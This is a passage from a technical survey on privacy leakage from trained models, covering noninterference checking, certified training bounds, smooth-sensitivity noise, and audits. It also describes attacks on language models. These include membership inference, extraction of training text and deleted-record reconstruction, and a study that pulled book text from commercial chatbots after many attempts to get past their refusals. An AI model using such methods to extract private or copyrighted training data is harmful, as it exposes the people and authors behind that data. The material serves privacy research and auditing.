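where in(π) stands for the public inputs of run π and out(π) for its outputs. Deciding whether a system satisfies a formula is called model checking. According to *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020), formulas that only say "for every run" are no harder to check than formulas about single runs. Systems that make random choices often need a weaker condition: for any two runs, there is a third with the secrets of the first and the outputs of the second. With "there is" in the formula, the memory needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes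 a cheaper method that follows the system only to a fixed depth, but it cannot always settle the question.

An analyst can also check an epistemic formula directly. If the observer has perfect recall, the checker must track the set of states the observer considers possible. If the formula describes what one observer knows about another's knowledge, the checker may need to track sets of these sets. In the four-patient example, the 16 datasets form 65,536 sets, and the number of sets of those sets has nearly 20,000 digits. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) credit van der Meyden and Shilov with finding that the complexity of the general problem is non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it.

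Noninterference avoids the worst of this because its formula concerns one observer and does not nest knowledge operators. For a related logic, *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) proves that exponential memory is enough when all nested knowledge belongs to the same observer.

### ENCOVER and the tax program

Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, in *ENCOVER* (2012), describe a tool that checks Java programs in three steps:

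1. It runs the program on symbols as well as actual values, so that it can explore every path.
2. For each output, it records the expression that the program prints and the condition on the inputs that leads there.
3. It writes a formula that is true if two secrets lead to different outputs, and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical and arithmetic formulas.

If the formula has no solution, the program is noninterfering. Any solution is a pair of secrets that an observer could tell apart. To check a release policy, the tool also requires the two secrets to agree on the permitted fact.

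One test program counts from zero to a fixed maximum, using one loop up to the secret number and a second loop for the rest. It prints the same list for every secret, but most methods reject it because the secret controls both loops. ENCOVER proved it noninterfering for 30 outputs in 143 seconds, but Z3 ran out of memory for 40 outputs. The general epistemic model checker MCMAS took 488 seconds for the 30-output version, even with numbers restricted to between −50 and 50, and its running time rose steeply on larger ranges.

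The main test was a 267-line program that handles tax records. Taxpayers can give part of their payment to a charity, which is allowed to learn only the total donated. With two taxpayers and a flat tax rate, ENCOVER confirmed in 6.5 seconds that the program follows this policy. With a rate that rises with income, it ran out of memory. ENCOVER reached an answer on 22 of 26 test cases.

### Why a training run is harder

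ENCOVER needs all inputs at the start and a limit on every loop, and it handles only integers. A training run could meet the first two conditions, but it has far more steps than the tax program. Each step also multiplies weights by values that, like the weights, depend on the secret records. Balliu and colleagues say Z3 could not handle products of unknowns.

Training also has too many possible paths to check. Many networks use units that return zero if their input is negative and otherwise return it unchanged, which is a branch in the program. Training a network with 100 such units on 1,000 examples, using each example once, involves 100,000 branches, so there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ paths. Model checking has a similar problem, since 100 weights of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states.

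An exact analysis is possible for very small training runs. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) wrote a whole training run as one optimization problem. The run had 128 examples, 10 weights and 14 steps, and any one training label could be wrong. A solver took 54 minutes to find the lowest and highest value that each weight could reach. Retraining with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn confirmed that these limits were exact.

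A useful model violates noninterference, so a faster exact method would detect the violation rather than certify the model. A provable statement has to be narrower, for example covering only a single answer and datasets close to the real one.

### A box around every reachable weight vector

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) proves statements of this kind. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to privacy. Alongside ordinary training, AGT keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. These limits form a box that contains every weight vector training could have reached if up to k records had been different.

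The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. At each step, training takes a batch of b records and computes each record's gradient, which says how that record would change each weight. AGT then does the following for each weight:

1. It finds limits on each record's gradient that hold for every weight vector in the current box. Training cuts off gradients beyond −γ and γ, so no record can contribute more than that.
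2. For the highest possible average, it drops the k lowest gradients and puts γ in their place. For the lowest, it drops the k highest and puts in −γ.
3. It moves the weight's limits by the learning rate α times these averages.

In symbols, if w_L and w_U are the weight's limits,

g_U = (sum of the b − k largest upper limits + kγ) / b

g_L = (sum of the b − k smallest lower limits − kγ) / b

w_L becomes w_L − αg_U, and w_U becomes w_U − αg_L.

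Suppose a weight starts at 0 and four records have gradients 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, with clipping bound γ = 1 and learning rate α = 0.1. Ordinary training moves the weight to −0.02. If any one record could have been different, the average gradient lies between −0.175 and 0.5, so the weight lies between −0.05 and 0.0175. AGT gives much narrower ranges for large batches because each record has less effect on the average. If the batch held 250 copies of each record, 1,000 in total, the range would be 250 times narrower.

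The box also contains many weight vectors that training could never reach. AGT assumes the worst k records separately for each weight, although the same k records would rarely be the worst for all of them. It also allows k changes in every batch. On the 10-weight problem, AGT took 2.2 seconds, but its ranges were about 22 times as wide in total as the exact ones. A box that is too wide can only make AGT miss a certificate it could have given.

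The proof assumes that the initial weights, the order of the data and the training settings stay the same when records change. If a developer chose the number of training steps by looking at the protected records, the box would not account for that choice.

### Noninterference for one answer around one dataset

To certify an answer, AGT runs the query through the network with an interval in place of each weight. Each layer turns intervals into new intervals, and the last one gives a range for the score. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calls such ranges "sound, if generally loose". If the whole range leads to the same label, then

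answer(q, D′) = answer(q, D)

for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most k records. Strict noninterference would require this for all datasets and all queries.

Let R be the set of datasets within k changes of the real one. A certified answer leaves all of R in the knowledge set K, so it passes the inclusion test R ⊆ K. Someone who already knows all but k of the records learns nothing about the rest from this answer. The certificate also covers information repeated in up to k records. If a diagnosis appears in ten records, a certificate for k = 10 shows that the answer would have been the same with a different diagnosis in all ten.

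If the four patients had the labels 1110, for example, the answer to query A would be 1 and would stay 1 if any single label changed, so a method could certify it for k = 1. With the true labels, 1010, changing the label of patient 1 or patient 3 would flip the answer, so no correct method could certify it for k = 1.

### Eye scans, film reviews and credit cards

Wicker and colleagues tested AGT on scans of the retina. They trained a small image network on scans they treated as public, then fine-tuned only its last hidden layer on 7,754 protected scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. Accuracy on drusen scans was between about 60% and 86%, depending on γ. A smaller γ lowered accuracy but let AGT certify more answers. For small k, AGT certified well over 90% of the answers on test scans.

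In another test, the language model GPT-2 turned film reviews into lists of 768 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was close to 80%, and AGT certified some answers for k as high as 50. Training took about 55 seconds with AGT and 25 seconds without it. The certificates weakened as training went on because the box grows with every step.

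Network depth is a greater obstacle. One test used 5.4 million American Express customer records to predict who would fail to repay credit card debt. With a four-layer network, AGT needed batches of more than a million records to certify 95% of test answers for k = 50. Wicker and colleagues left out the effect of such large batches on accuracy, so the test shows what AGT can certify but not whether the resulting model would be useful.

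### How a certificate can give away the records

Releasing every certified answer and refusing the rest can disclose more than the original model would. Suppose the four-patient system does this with k = 1. A majority among three patients is certain to stay the same after any single change only if all three have the same label. When the system answers 1 to query A, the observer therefore learns that patients 1, 2 and 3 are all positive. The original model's answer of 1 would have revealed only that at least two of them were.

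The certificate was correct for the answer but did not cover the decision to release it. That decision also depends on the protected labels, and changing one label could turn the answer into a refusal. Publishing the certificate with the answer would reveal the same information, as would adding noise only to uncertified answers if the observer could detect the noise.

More careful certification can't remove this problem. If a query's answer had a certificate for k = 1 under every possible dataset, we could turn any dataset into any other, one record at a time, without changing the answer. So if the answer depends on the records, some datasets have no certificate, and whether the real dataset has one depends on its records.

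### Smooth sensitivity

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith had met this difficulty in databases and proposed a solution in 2007. The local sensitivity of an output is the largest change that replacing one record of the actual dataset could cause. Noise fitted to it would leak, because it can be zero for one dataset and large for a neighbor. Smooth sensitivity also takes more distant datasets into account, but gives them less weight:

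SS(D) = the maximum over k of e^(−βk) · A_k(D).

Here, A_k(D) is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset within k changes of D, and β is a small positive number. SS changes by a factor of at most e^β between neighboring datasets, so the amount of noise reveals little about any one record. For a yes-or-no answer with a certificate for k changes, Sosnin and colleagues show that SS is at most e^(−βk).

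The system treats the label as the number 0 or 1, adds noise and returns 1 if the result is above 0.5. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution with scale 6 · SS/ε, which occasionally produces very large values. If β is at most ε/6, the answer is ε-differentially private. For ε = 1, this noise flips the label 13% of the time with a certificate for k = 20, and 0.09% of the time with one for k = 50. Ordinary noise, whose scale doesn't depend on the dataset, flips it 30% of the time. In Wicker and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than ordinary noise allowed.

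This guarantee also requires that the quantity that sets the noise change by a factor of at most e^β between neighbors, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*. AGT's limit has this property if the developer tries every k up to a fixed maximum. The box for D with k changes lies inside the box for a neighbor with k + 1 changes, because the extra change covers the record on which the two datasets differ. But each value of k requires another run of AGT, so both research groups recommend trying about ten values or fewer.

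Suppose a developer tries only k = 10 and k = 50. If one dataset has a certificate for exactly 50 changes, it can have a neighbor with a certificate for only 49, and the system would treat the neighbor as if its certificate covered only 10. With ε = 1, the system would flip the label 0.09% of the time for the first dataset and 37% of the time for the second. These rates differ by a factor of about 400, but ε = 1 allows a factor of only 2.7. The example shows that not every upper limit on the smooth sensitivity can set the noise, contrary to what Sosnin and colleagues state. Trying every value of k up to the maximum would restore the guarantee. The values of ε calculated with gaps in the list are too low.

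### From one answer to a whole trace

If every answer in a trace has a certificate for the same k, then all datasets within k changes of the real one give the same trace, by the same induction as for permitted facts. R therefore lies inside K however many certified answers the trace contains. The box depends only on training, so it does not grow with the number of queries.

However, the observer chooses the queries. Any model that gives two different labels has a boundary between them, and AGT cannot certify answers to queries very close to it. An observer who knows two queries with different labels can repeatedly halve the distance between them, locating the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance after 20 steps. The system would have to answer these queries without a certificate or refuse them, and refusing leaks information about the training data.

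Adding noise based on smooth sensitivity to every answer avoids the leak, but each answer then uses part of a privacy budget. As calculated earlier, a total of ε = 1 over 1,000 answers leaves about 0.0063 for each, with a small δ. Because β can be at most a sixth of each answer's ε, distant datasets count almost as much as near ones. To keep the chance of a flipped label below 10%, a single answer with ε = 1 needs a certificate for 22 changed records. Each of the 1,000 answers would need a certificate for about 8,300, but those on the film reviews covered at most 50.

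### Votes among separately trained models

As in PATE, a developer can train models on separate parts of the records and let them vote. Even without noise, the vote gives a certificate similar to AGT's, without any analysis of the training. Changing one record affects only one model, so it reduces the winning answer's lead by at most two votes. If the lead is m votes, the answer stays the same for any k changes with 2k < m. For instance, if the vote is 1,600 to 1,400, no set of 99 changes can alter the answer.

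Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with published results for this voting method, which Levine and Feizi call deep partition aggregation. The task was to recognize handwritten digits after someone had altered some of the training labels. The certificates were meant to resist sabotage, but they have the same form. Voting gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every scenario, but it required 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, whereas AGT took a few seconds.

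Voting works with any kind of model, however deep, because the proof depends only on the vote counts. However, each model learns from a small fraction of the records, and the system has to run all the models for every query. If copies of a record are in several parts, changing all of them can change several votes. The winning answer's lead also depends on the protected records, so a system that refused to answer after close votes would leak in the same way as the four-patient system, though PATE's noise limits this leak.

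### Numerical predictions and noisy weights

Ghitu and Wicker extended AGT to models that predict numbers, such as house prices. Adding ordinary noise requires a known limit on how far one record could move a prediction. Often there is none, but AGT's box provides one. On California house prices with ε = 1, the average error was 4.5 times lower than with noise set for the worst possible dataset. A voting ensemble that averaged its models' predictions was even more accurate. When they allowed a small δ, the most accurate method applied AGT to each model in the ensemble.

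Their second method treats the trained weights as the output, uses the box to bound how much they could change, and releases them once with added noise. As with DP-SGD, the guarantee then covers every trace. This removes the budget for each answer, the main obstacle to using AGT for long traces. The proof still requires the developer to try every value of k or find another way to keep the noise from changing too quickly between neighbors.

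They tested this method on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, after reducing each image to eight numbers. With δ = 0.00001, the released model was about as accurate as one without privacy, even at ε = 1, but so was a model trained with DP-SGD under the same conditions. Without δ, their method needed ε of about 15 to reach that accuracy, which is very weak protection. On a larger task, judging the sentiment of sentences, privately training a language model worked better than their method in most settings.

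Noise on the weights also becomes harder to control as models grow. For a model with p weights, β can be at most ε/(6p). With ε = 1, that limit is 1/270 for the digit model, which has 45 weights. For a model with a billion weights, it would be one in six billion, so a tighter box around the real dataset would hardly reduce the noise. Ghitu and Wicker recommend the method for compact models, or for a small trainable part of a larger one.

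### The size of the models

The table shows the sizes of the certified parts in some of these experiments. The weight counts for the film reviews and house prices follow from the number of inputs and hidden units.

| Task | Part that the certificate covers | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy problem, exact limits | 10 weights | 128 |
| Handwritten digits, noisy weights | 45 weights | 28,596 |
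| House prices | One hidden layer, 641 weights | 20,640 |
| Film reviews | One hidden layer, about 77,000 weights | 40,000 |
| Credit card debt | Four layers with 128 units each | 5.4 million |

None of these experiments certified the training of a whole language model. GPT-2 converted each film review into numbers, but its weights stayed fixed, and Wicker and colleagues assumed that its training data was public. The answers were also single labels or numbers. To certify a paragraph of text, AGT would have to show that every word choice stays the same, even where two words were almost equally likely.

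## What attacks recover as queries accumulate

Few language models come with a proven upper bound on leakage, so most evidence of what they leak comes from attacks. An attacker sends queries, reads the answers and makes a claim about the training data, for example that it contains a certain email. Researchers who know the data then check how often such claims are right. Their results give lower bounds on what a feasible observer can learn.

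### How researchers score an attack

Besides membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data), researchers test extraction and reconstruction. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output training text. In reconstruction, the attacker works out a record from answers that need not contain it, as in the four-patient example.

In the usual extraction test, the tester takes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most studies have required an exact match, which misses a copy with one word changed.

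A membership inference attack gives each document a score, and a high score suggests that the document was in the training data. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random training document (a "member") scores higher than a random document outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC is an average, it can be low even when an attack exposes some members with certainty. An attack that identified one member in ten with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of only 0.55. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, for instance the share of members that the attack flags when it wrongly flags 1% of other documents.

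Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when members are rare. If 2,000 of a million documents were in the training data, an attack that flags 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members would flag 76 members and 9,980 non-members, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LiRA, the attack for which Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models. When members were realistically rare and the model did not overfit its training data, the share of LiRA's flags that were correct fell from nearly 100% to much less.

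### The chance that a passage appears at least once

A language model that picks its words at random can give many different answers to the same prompt. Suppose each answer has probability p of containing a certain training passage. If the answers are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the passage appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a measure of extraction on this formula. The usual test makes the model choose the most probable token at every step, so repeating the test gives the same result. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B had to reproduce 50 tokens. The correct token was the most probable one at 49 steps and the second most probable at the other, so the usual test always fails on this passage. When the model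 instead sampled each token from its predicted probabilities, each answer reproduced the passage with probability 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

| Chance per answer | Chance in 10 answers | Chance in 1,000 answers | Answers needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% | 230 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | About 230,000 |

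Hayes and colleagues also measured how extraction grows with repeated answers, using 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. When the models always chose the most probable token, the version with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of the emails and the version with 12 billion completed 3.07%. When the models chose tokens at random, the shares rose with more answers and levelled off at 9.04% and 16.07%. They levelled off because the models chose each token from the 40 most probable ones, so they could never produce a passage that needs a less probable token. The larger model needed only 40 answers per email before more than 3.07% of the emails each had a 90% chance of appearing.

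A passage can appear in the trace without the observer learning anything. If a model outputs random six-digit numbers, a particular patient's number has a 63% chance of appearing within a million answers, even if the model was never trained on it. The observer would have no reason to pick it out. The researchers therefore ran the same test on emails that were not in Pythia's training data. After 500,000 answers per email, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Memorization likely explains nearly all the matches. An attacker may still need an outside check to recognize the right answer, such as trying a credit card number.

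In their 2025 study of membership inference, Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to a model with 140 million weights. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were in its training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 answers for a 90% chance of success. An attack can therefore identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

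A larger sampling experiment used Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes 304 runs intended to generate about 2.7 million continuations in total. The attack identified 888 groups of outputs as possible copies, and 85 of them matched training data, about one for every 32,000 continuations. The matches came from 70 distinct training records, so some later matches repeated sequences the attack had already recovered.

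### Books recovered one answer at a time

The formula for independent answers does not apply when each answer becomes the starting point for the next. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered books from four commercial models this way. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact passage |
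|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. It also leaves out earlier attempts to get past refusals, 258 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had been trained, and none could continue even its opening.

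GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from later chapters, they could recover text that the first attempt had missed. The 4.0%, which still amounts to about 3,200 words, therefore partly reflects where the first attempt stopped.

### Evidence from many documents

Evidence accumulates differently in membership inference, where most attacks score a document using the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Asking for the same probabilities again adds nothing, but an observer can combine the scores of many documents from one source.

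In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's data and training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and predictability. They then repeated a late stage of the training, covering 50 billion tokens, and added one document chosen at random from each pair. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which contained none of these documents.

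The main test used 4,832 pairs in which the added document was new to the model and appeared once. The attack compared the probabilities given by the two models and had an AUC of 0.767, but it detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for how much the scores varied within each document raised this to 8.8%. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were much easier to detect, and the attack caught 52% when they had a separate threshold.

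Combining documents raised the AUC to 0.949 when the attack compared the average score of 10 members with that of 10 non-members, and to 0.990 with 20 of each. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the collection had been used in training. A hospital's model might therefore reveal little about whether it was trained on one patient's notes, but make it easy to tell that it was trained on the hospital's notes.

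These figures assume that the observer has similar documents known to be outside the training data, and a comparison model trained without the collection. No real attacker would have the exact comparison model. The test needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a published version from before the final training stage. The attacks also need token probabilities, which a service that returns only text may not provide.

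Repeated training on a document also makes its membership easier to detect. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack caught 6% of member research papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times, and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each repetition count. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained a model for ten passes over the same dataset. The AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

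### Linked questions about secrets in prompts

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) directly measured how leakage grows over a series of related queries, although the secrets were in users' prompts, not in training data. The study simulated small firms that disguise their prices and costs before asking a language model for advice. The observer, the company running the model, knew how the disguises worked and tried to estimate each firm's profit margins to within five percentage points.

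One disguise replaced the numbers with random ones in the same order. The observer recovered 25.0% of the margins after one prompt and 59.4% after 16 prompts about the same numbers. Testing only single prompts would not have revealed this risk, since three of the four disguises in the study then gave the observer an advantage of at most 4.4 percentage points over guessing from public statistics.

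Choosing a new random disguise for each prompt protected the margins less well than reusing one. The same attack recovered 29.4 percentage points more margins with fresh disguises, because each one gave the observer another independent reading of the same numbers. The observer can average these readings, just as repeating a question averages out fresh noise. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), another study of secrets in prompts, found that choosing questions adaptively raised the recovery of four-digit numbers from 44% to 82% on one model but did not help on another. These rates do not carry over to training data, which affects answers only through the weights, but they show that testing a single answer can be very misleading.

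### Test sets that give the answer away

Some published success rates for membership inference measure differences between documents rather than what the model learned from them. The test set WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. A program that recognized recent names and events could separate the two groups without querying the model. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that such programs could beat the best reported attacks on several test sets with this kind of flaw.

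*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built a more careful test from nine kinds of OLMo 2 training data. It matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. After this matching, a program that saw only the text did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Among 18 attacks on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, the best average AUC was 0.68. When the two groups were deliberately mismatched, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

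One of the best attacks in this test compares how predictable a text is to the model with how much ordinary compression software can shrink it. On the smallest model, its AUC was 0.63. Banaei and colleagues got only 0.517 with the same kind of attack on a model of the same size, but they had matched documents by their predictability to the model before the added training, which *OLMo-Detect* did not do. Some of the attack's apparent success may therefore come from members being easier to predict even before that training. But predictability may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different texts, and Shi and colleagues found that curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data.

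### Near-copies of a record

Matching the two groups does not solve the problem of near-copies. News websites often reprint the same agency story with small changes, so a model may have been trained on almost all of an article's text but not on that exact version. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Pythia 2.8B on news articles, separately varying whether an article was in the training data and whether its near-copies were.

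The attack's threshold was set so that it would wrongly flag an article 1% of the time when neither the article nor a near-copy was in the data. When only a near-copy was in the data, the attack wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. A simpler attack, set to a false positive rate of 5%, wrongly flagged the article 88% of the time when only a near-copy was in the data, but only 1.2% of the time when neither was.

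Removing articles that were at least 80% similar and retraining the model did not fix this. Near-copies that were 50% to 70% similar still caused false accusations 92% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. Paraphrases with different wording caused them 10% of the time.

Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on the policy. If the policy protects the article's content, the attack has correctly detected that the model learned it from somewhere. But the result proves almost nothing about whether a developer used one particular copy. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, an attacker who knew that the training data contained near-copies of a passage could still tell almost perfectly whether it also contained the exact passage, but real attackers rarely know about the near-copies.

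Even documents that merely share a subject with the training data can distort the test's results. Banaei and colleagues found that adding research papers to the training data raised the average log-probability per token of other, unused papers by about 0.042. Including a particular paper raised its own value by only 0.023 more than that of its unused partner. An attacker who compared two models without suitable non-members could easily mistake the general increase for evidence that a particular paper was included.

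### Turning an attack into a lower bound on epsilon

Privacy auditing uses membership inference to test a claim of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. If TPR is an attack's true positive rate and FPR is its false positive rate, the guarantee requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranged, as in *SnapAudit* (2025), this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

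Suppose an attack flags a record in 20% of the models trained with it and 1% of those trained without it, and δ is negligible. Then ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the proof or the code would have to contain an error. OLMo 2 comes with no such claim, but a true positive rate of 3.8% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to an ε of at least 1.3, before allowing for sampling error.

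An auditor can only estimate the two rates from a limited number of trials. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains how to calculate a confidence interval for each rate and compare the resulting lower bound on ε with the claimed guarantee. The number of trials limits how high that bound can be. If an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 trials with the record and 1,000 without it, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The audit could then show only that ε is at least about 5.8, even if the model revealed the record every time.

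Audited values can also fall far below the proven bound. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average audited ε of 0.086 in one test of a privately trained Pythia 1B with a proven ε of 5. The proof allows a record to change an observer's odds by a factor of up to about 148, while the audit shows only that they can change by a factor of about 1.09.

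The gap is much smaller when the auditor has more access. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that audits of private training can come within 30% of the proven ε. The first audits to come that close let the attacker choose how the tested record would change the weights during training. This suggests that the proofs are often nearly tight for the observer they assume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that this observer sees the model after every training step, whereas a customer sees only answers.

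A customer may therefore learn much less than the proof allows, but a low audit result does not show this, because the attack may have been weak. So a developer with a proven ε of 5 cannot advertise 0.086 instead.

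## Deleted records, withdrawn permission and updated models

The conditions in earlier sections assume that the training data stays the same and that the set of permitted facts only grows. In practice, patients withdraw consent, employees leave, and customers ask companies to delete their records. An observer who has saved a model's earlier answers still knows what they revealed, and may learn more by comparing them with an updated model's answers.

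### When the hospital withdraws permission

Suppose the hospital with four patients adopts the count policy and its model returns 2. As before, the knowledge set K and the set R of datasets that must stay possible both contain the same six datasets. If the hospital then withdraws permission, R grows back to all 16 datasets but K still contains six, so the test R ⊆ K fails. The test would fail even if the hospital switched the model off, because the knowledge set of an observer with perfect recall never grows.

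Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, avoid this by judging each step separately. Whatever the observer newly learns at a step, the policy in force at that step must permit it. If R comes from the current policy, the condition is

K(new) ⊇ K(old) ∩ R.

A dataset may leave the knowledge set K only if the current policy allows the observer to rule it out. Switching the model off no longer violates the condition, because K stays the same. Naumann's corrected condition for programs that take queries has a similar form.

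Under this condition, an observer with a good memory can be easier to protect against than one with a poor memory. Suppose the model outputs the count and then a fixed message, "please wait". The hospital then withdraws permission, and the model outputs the count again.

| Observer | Datasets possible before the last output | Datasets possible after it | Does the last output pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
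| Remembers every output | 6 | 6 | Yes, the observer learns nothing new |
| Remembers only the latest output | 16 | 6 | No, the observer learns the count without permission |

Askarov and Chong therefore require the condition to hold for all observers, whatever they remember. Ahmadian and Balliu argue in *Dynamic Policies Revisited* that this can be too strict when only one kind of observer is realistic. They also show that the condition can be too lenient. In their example, a program shows Eve the average of Alice's and Bob's salaries, with permission from both. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve Bob's salary. Eve can now calculate Alice's salary, but the program still meets the condition, because Eve had permission to learn each number when she saw it.

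### Observers who forget

Ahmadian and Balliu return to the test R ⊆ K, but ask the developer to choose the observer it applies to. For observers with perfect recall or a limited memory, they also check every policy change. A change is inconsistent if it forbids an observer from knowing something they already know, as Alice's does for an Eve with perfect recall. The developer can reject an inconsistent change or repair it by replacing R with R ∩ K. The repaired policy permits the observer to keep what they know, and the person who asked for the change can see that they are getting less than they wanted.

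They also define a forgetful observer, whose knowledge resets whenever the policy changes, except that they remember how many outputs they have seen. Real people can't forget on command, but the definition serves to require that the system stop disclosing something, whatever people already know. For example, a former employee may have copied the company's files, but the system should still deny them access.

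In the hospital example, the repeated count fails for the forgetful observer, while a "no access" message would pass. But the salary program also passes, because the forgetful observer no longer knows the average, so a system that meets only this condition can still help someone with a good memory work out a secret.

If every change of policy is consistent, a program that is secure against an observer with perfect recall is also secure against the weaker observers. Ahmadian and Balliu built a tool based on ENCOVER to check these conditions and tried it on a 659-line social network program. After a user stopped following someone, the program showed the user no more of that person's posts, so it was secure against a forgetful observer. For an observer with perfect recall, the tool reported an inconsistent policy, because the former follower had already seen some posts. Each check took less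 than a second.

*Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy* (Li and Zhang, 2021) traces some of the disagreement about such programs to the difference between two kinds of policy. A persistent policy lets a system repeat anything it has already revealed, and a transient policy does not. Someone who rents a book and takes notes may reasonably expect to keep the notes when the rental ends. After taking a payment, a shop should not use the card number again, even though it has already seen it.

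To enforce a transient policy, Li and Zhang measure what the latest output reveals by itself. Subtracting the observer's earlier knowledge would not work, because an observer with perfect memory learns nothing new when the model repeats a card number. A request to delete a training record usually calls for a transient policy, since the person wants the model to stop disclosing the record even to people who have seen it.

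### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

Suppose patient 1 asks the hospital to delete their record. The new model stores only patients 2, 3 and 4, so it returns their majority label, 0, for every query. An observer who knows which record was deleted sends query A before and after the deletion and gets 1, then 0. Neither answer alone reveals anyone's label. But of the eight datasets that fit the first answer, only 1010 and 1100 also fit the second, so patient 1 must be positive and patient 4 negative. The two answers together reveal these labels even though the hospital retrained its model perfectly.

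An observer may also be able to identify which record was deleted. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes simple attacks that do this. They rely on the fact that a useful model usually fits its training data better than other data.

Even very simple models can reveal a whole record this way. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a person by a weight and adding the results. If w_old and w_new are the weights before and after the deletion of a person with features x, then

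C(w_old − w_new) = αx.

Here α is a single number, and C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together, which an attacker can estimate from similar public data. Multiplying C by the change in the weights gives the deleted record up to an unknown scale. The attacker can find the scale from the model's constant term, which acts as a feature equal to 1 in every record. The recovery was nearly perfect, although membership inference against a single model of this kind did little better than guessing. The attack needs the weights, but if a linear model returns exact scores, an observer can calculate them with about one well-chosen query per weight.

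Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, did a similar comparison with language models. They fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on a collection of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 10% of the collection. Their attacker knew the beginning of each deleted text and could see the probabilities that both versions gave to the next word. For Phi-1.5, the attack scored each candidate word by

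p_old² ÷ p_new.

Suppose the old model gives one word a probability of 20% and the new model gives it 2%, while both give another word 50%. The scores are 2 and 0.5, so the attacker picks the first word, even though the old model gives the second a higher probability. The attack favors words that became less likely after the deletion, because the deleted text probably contained them.

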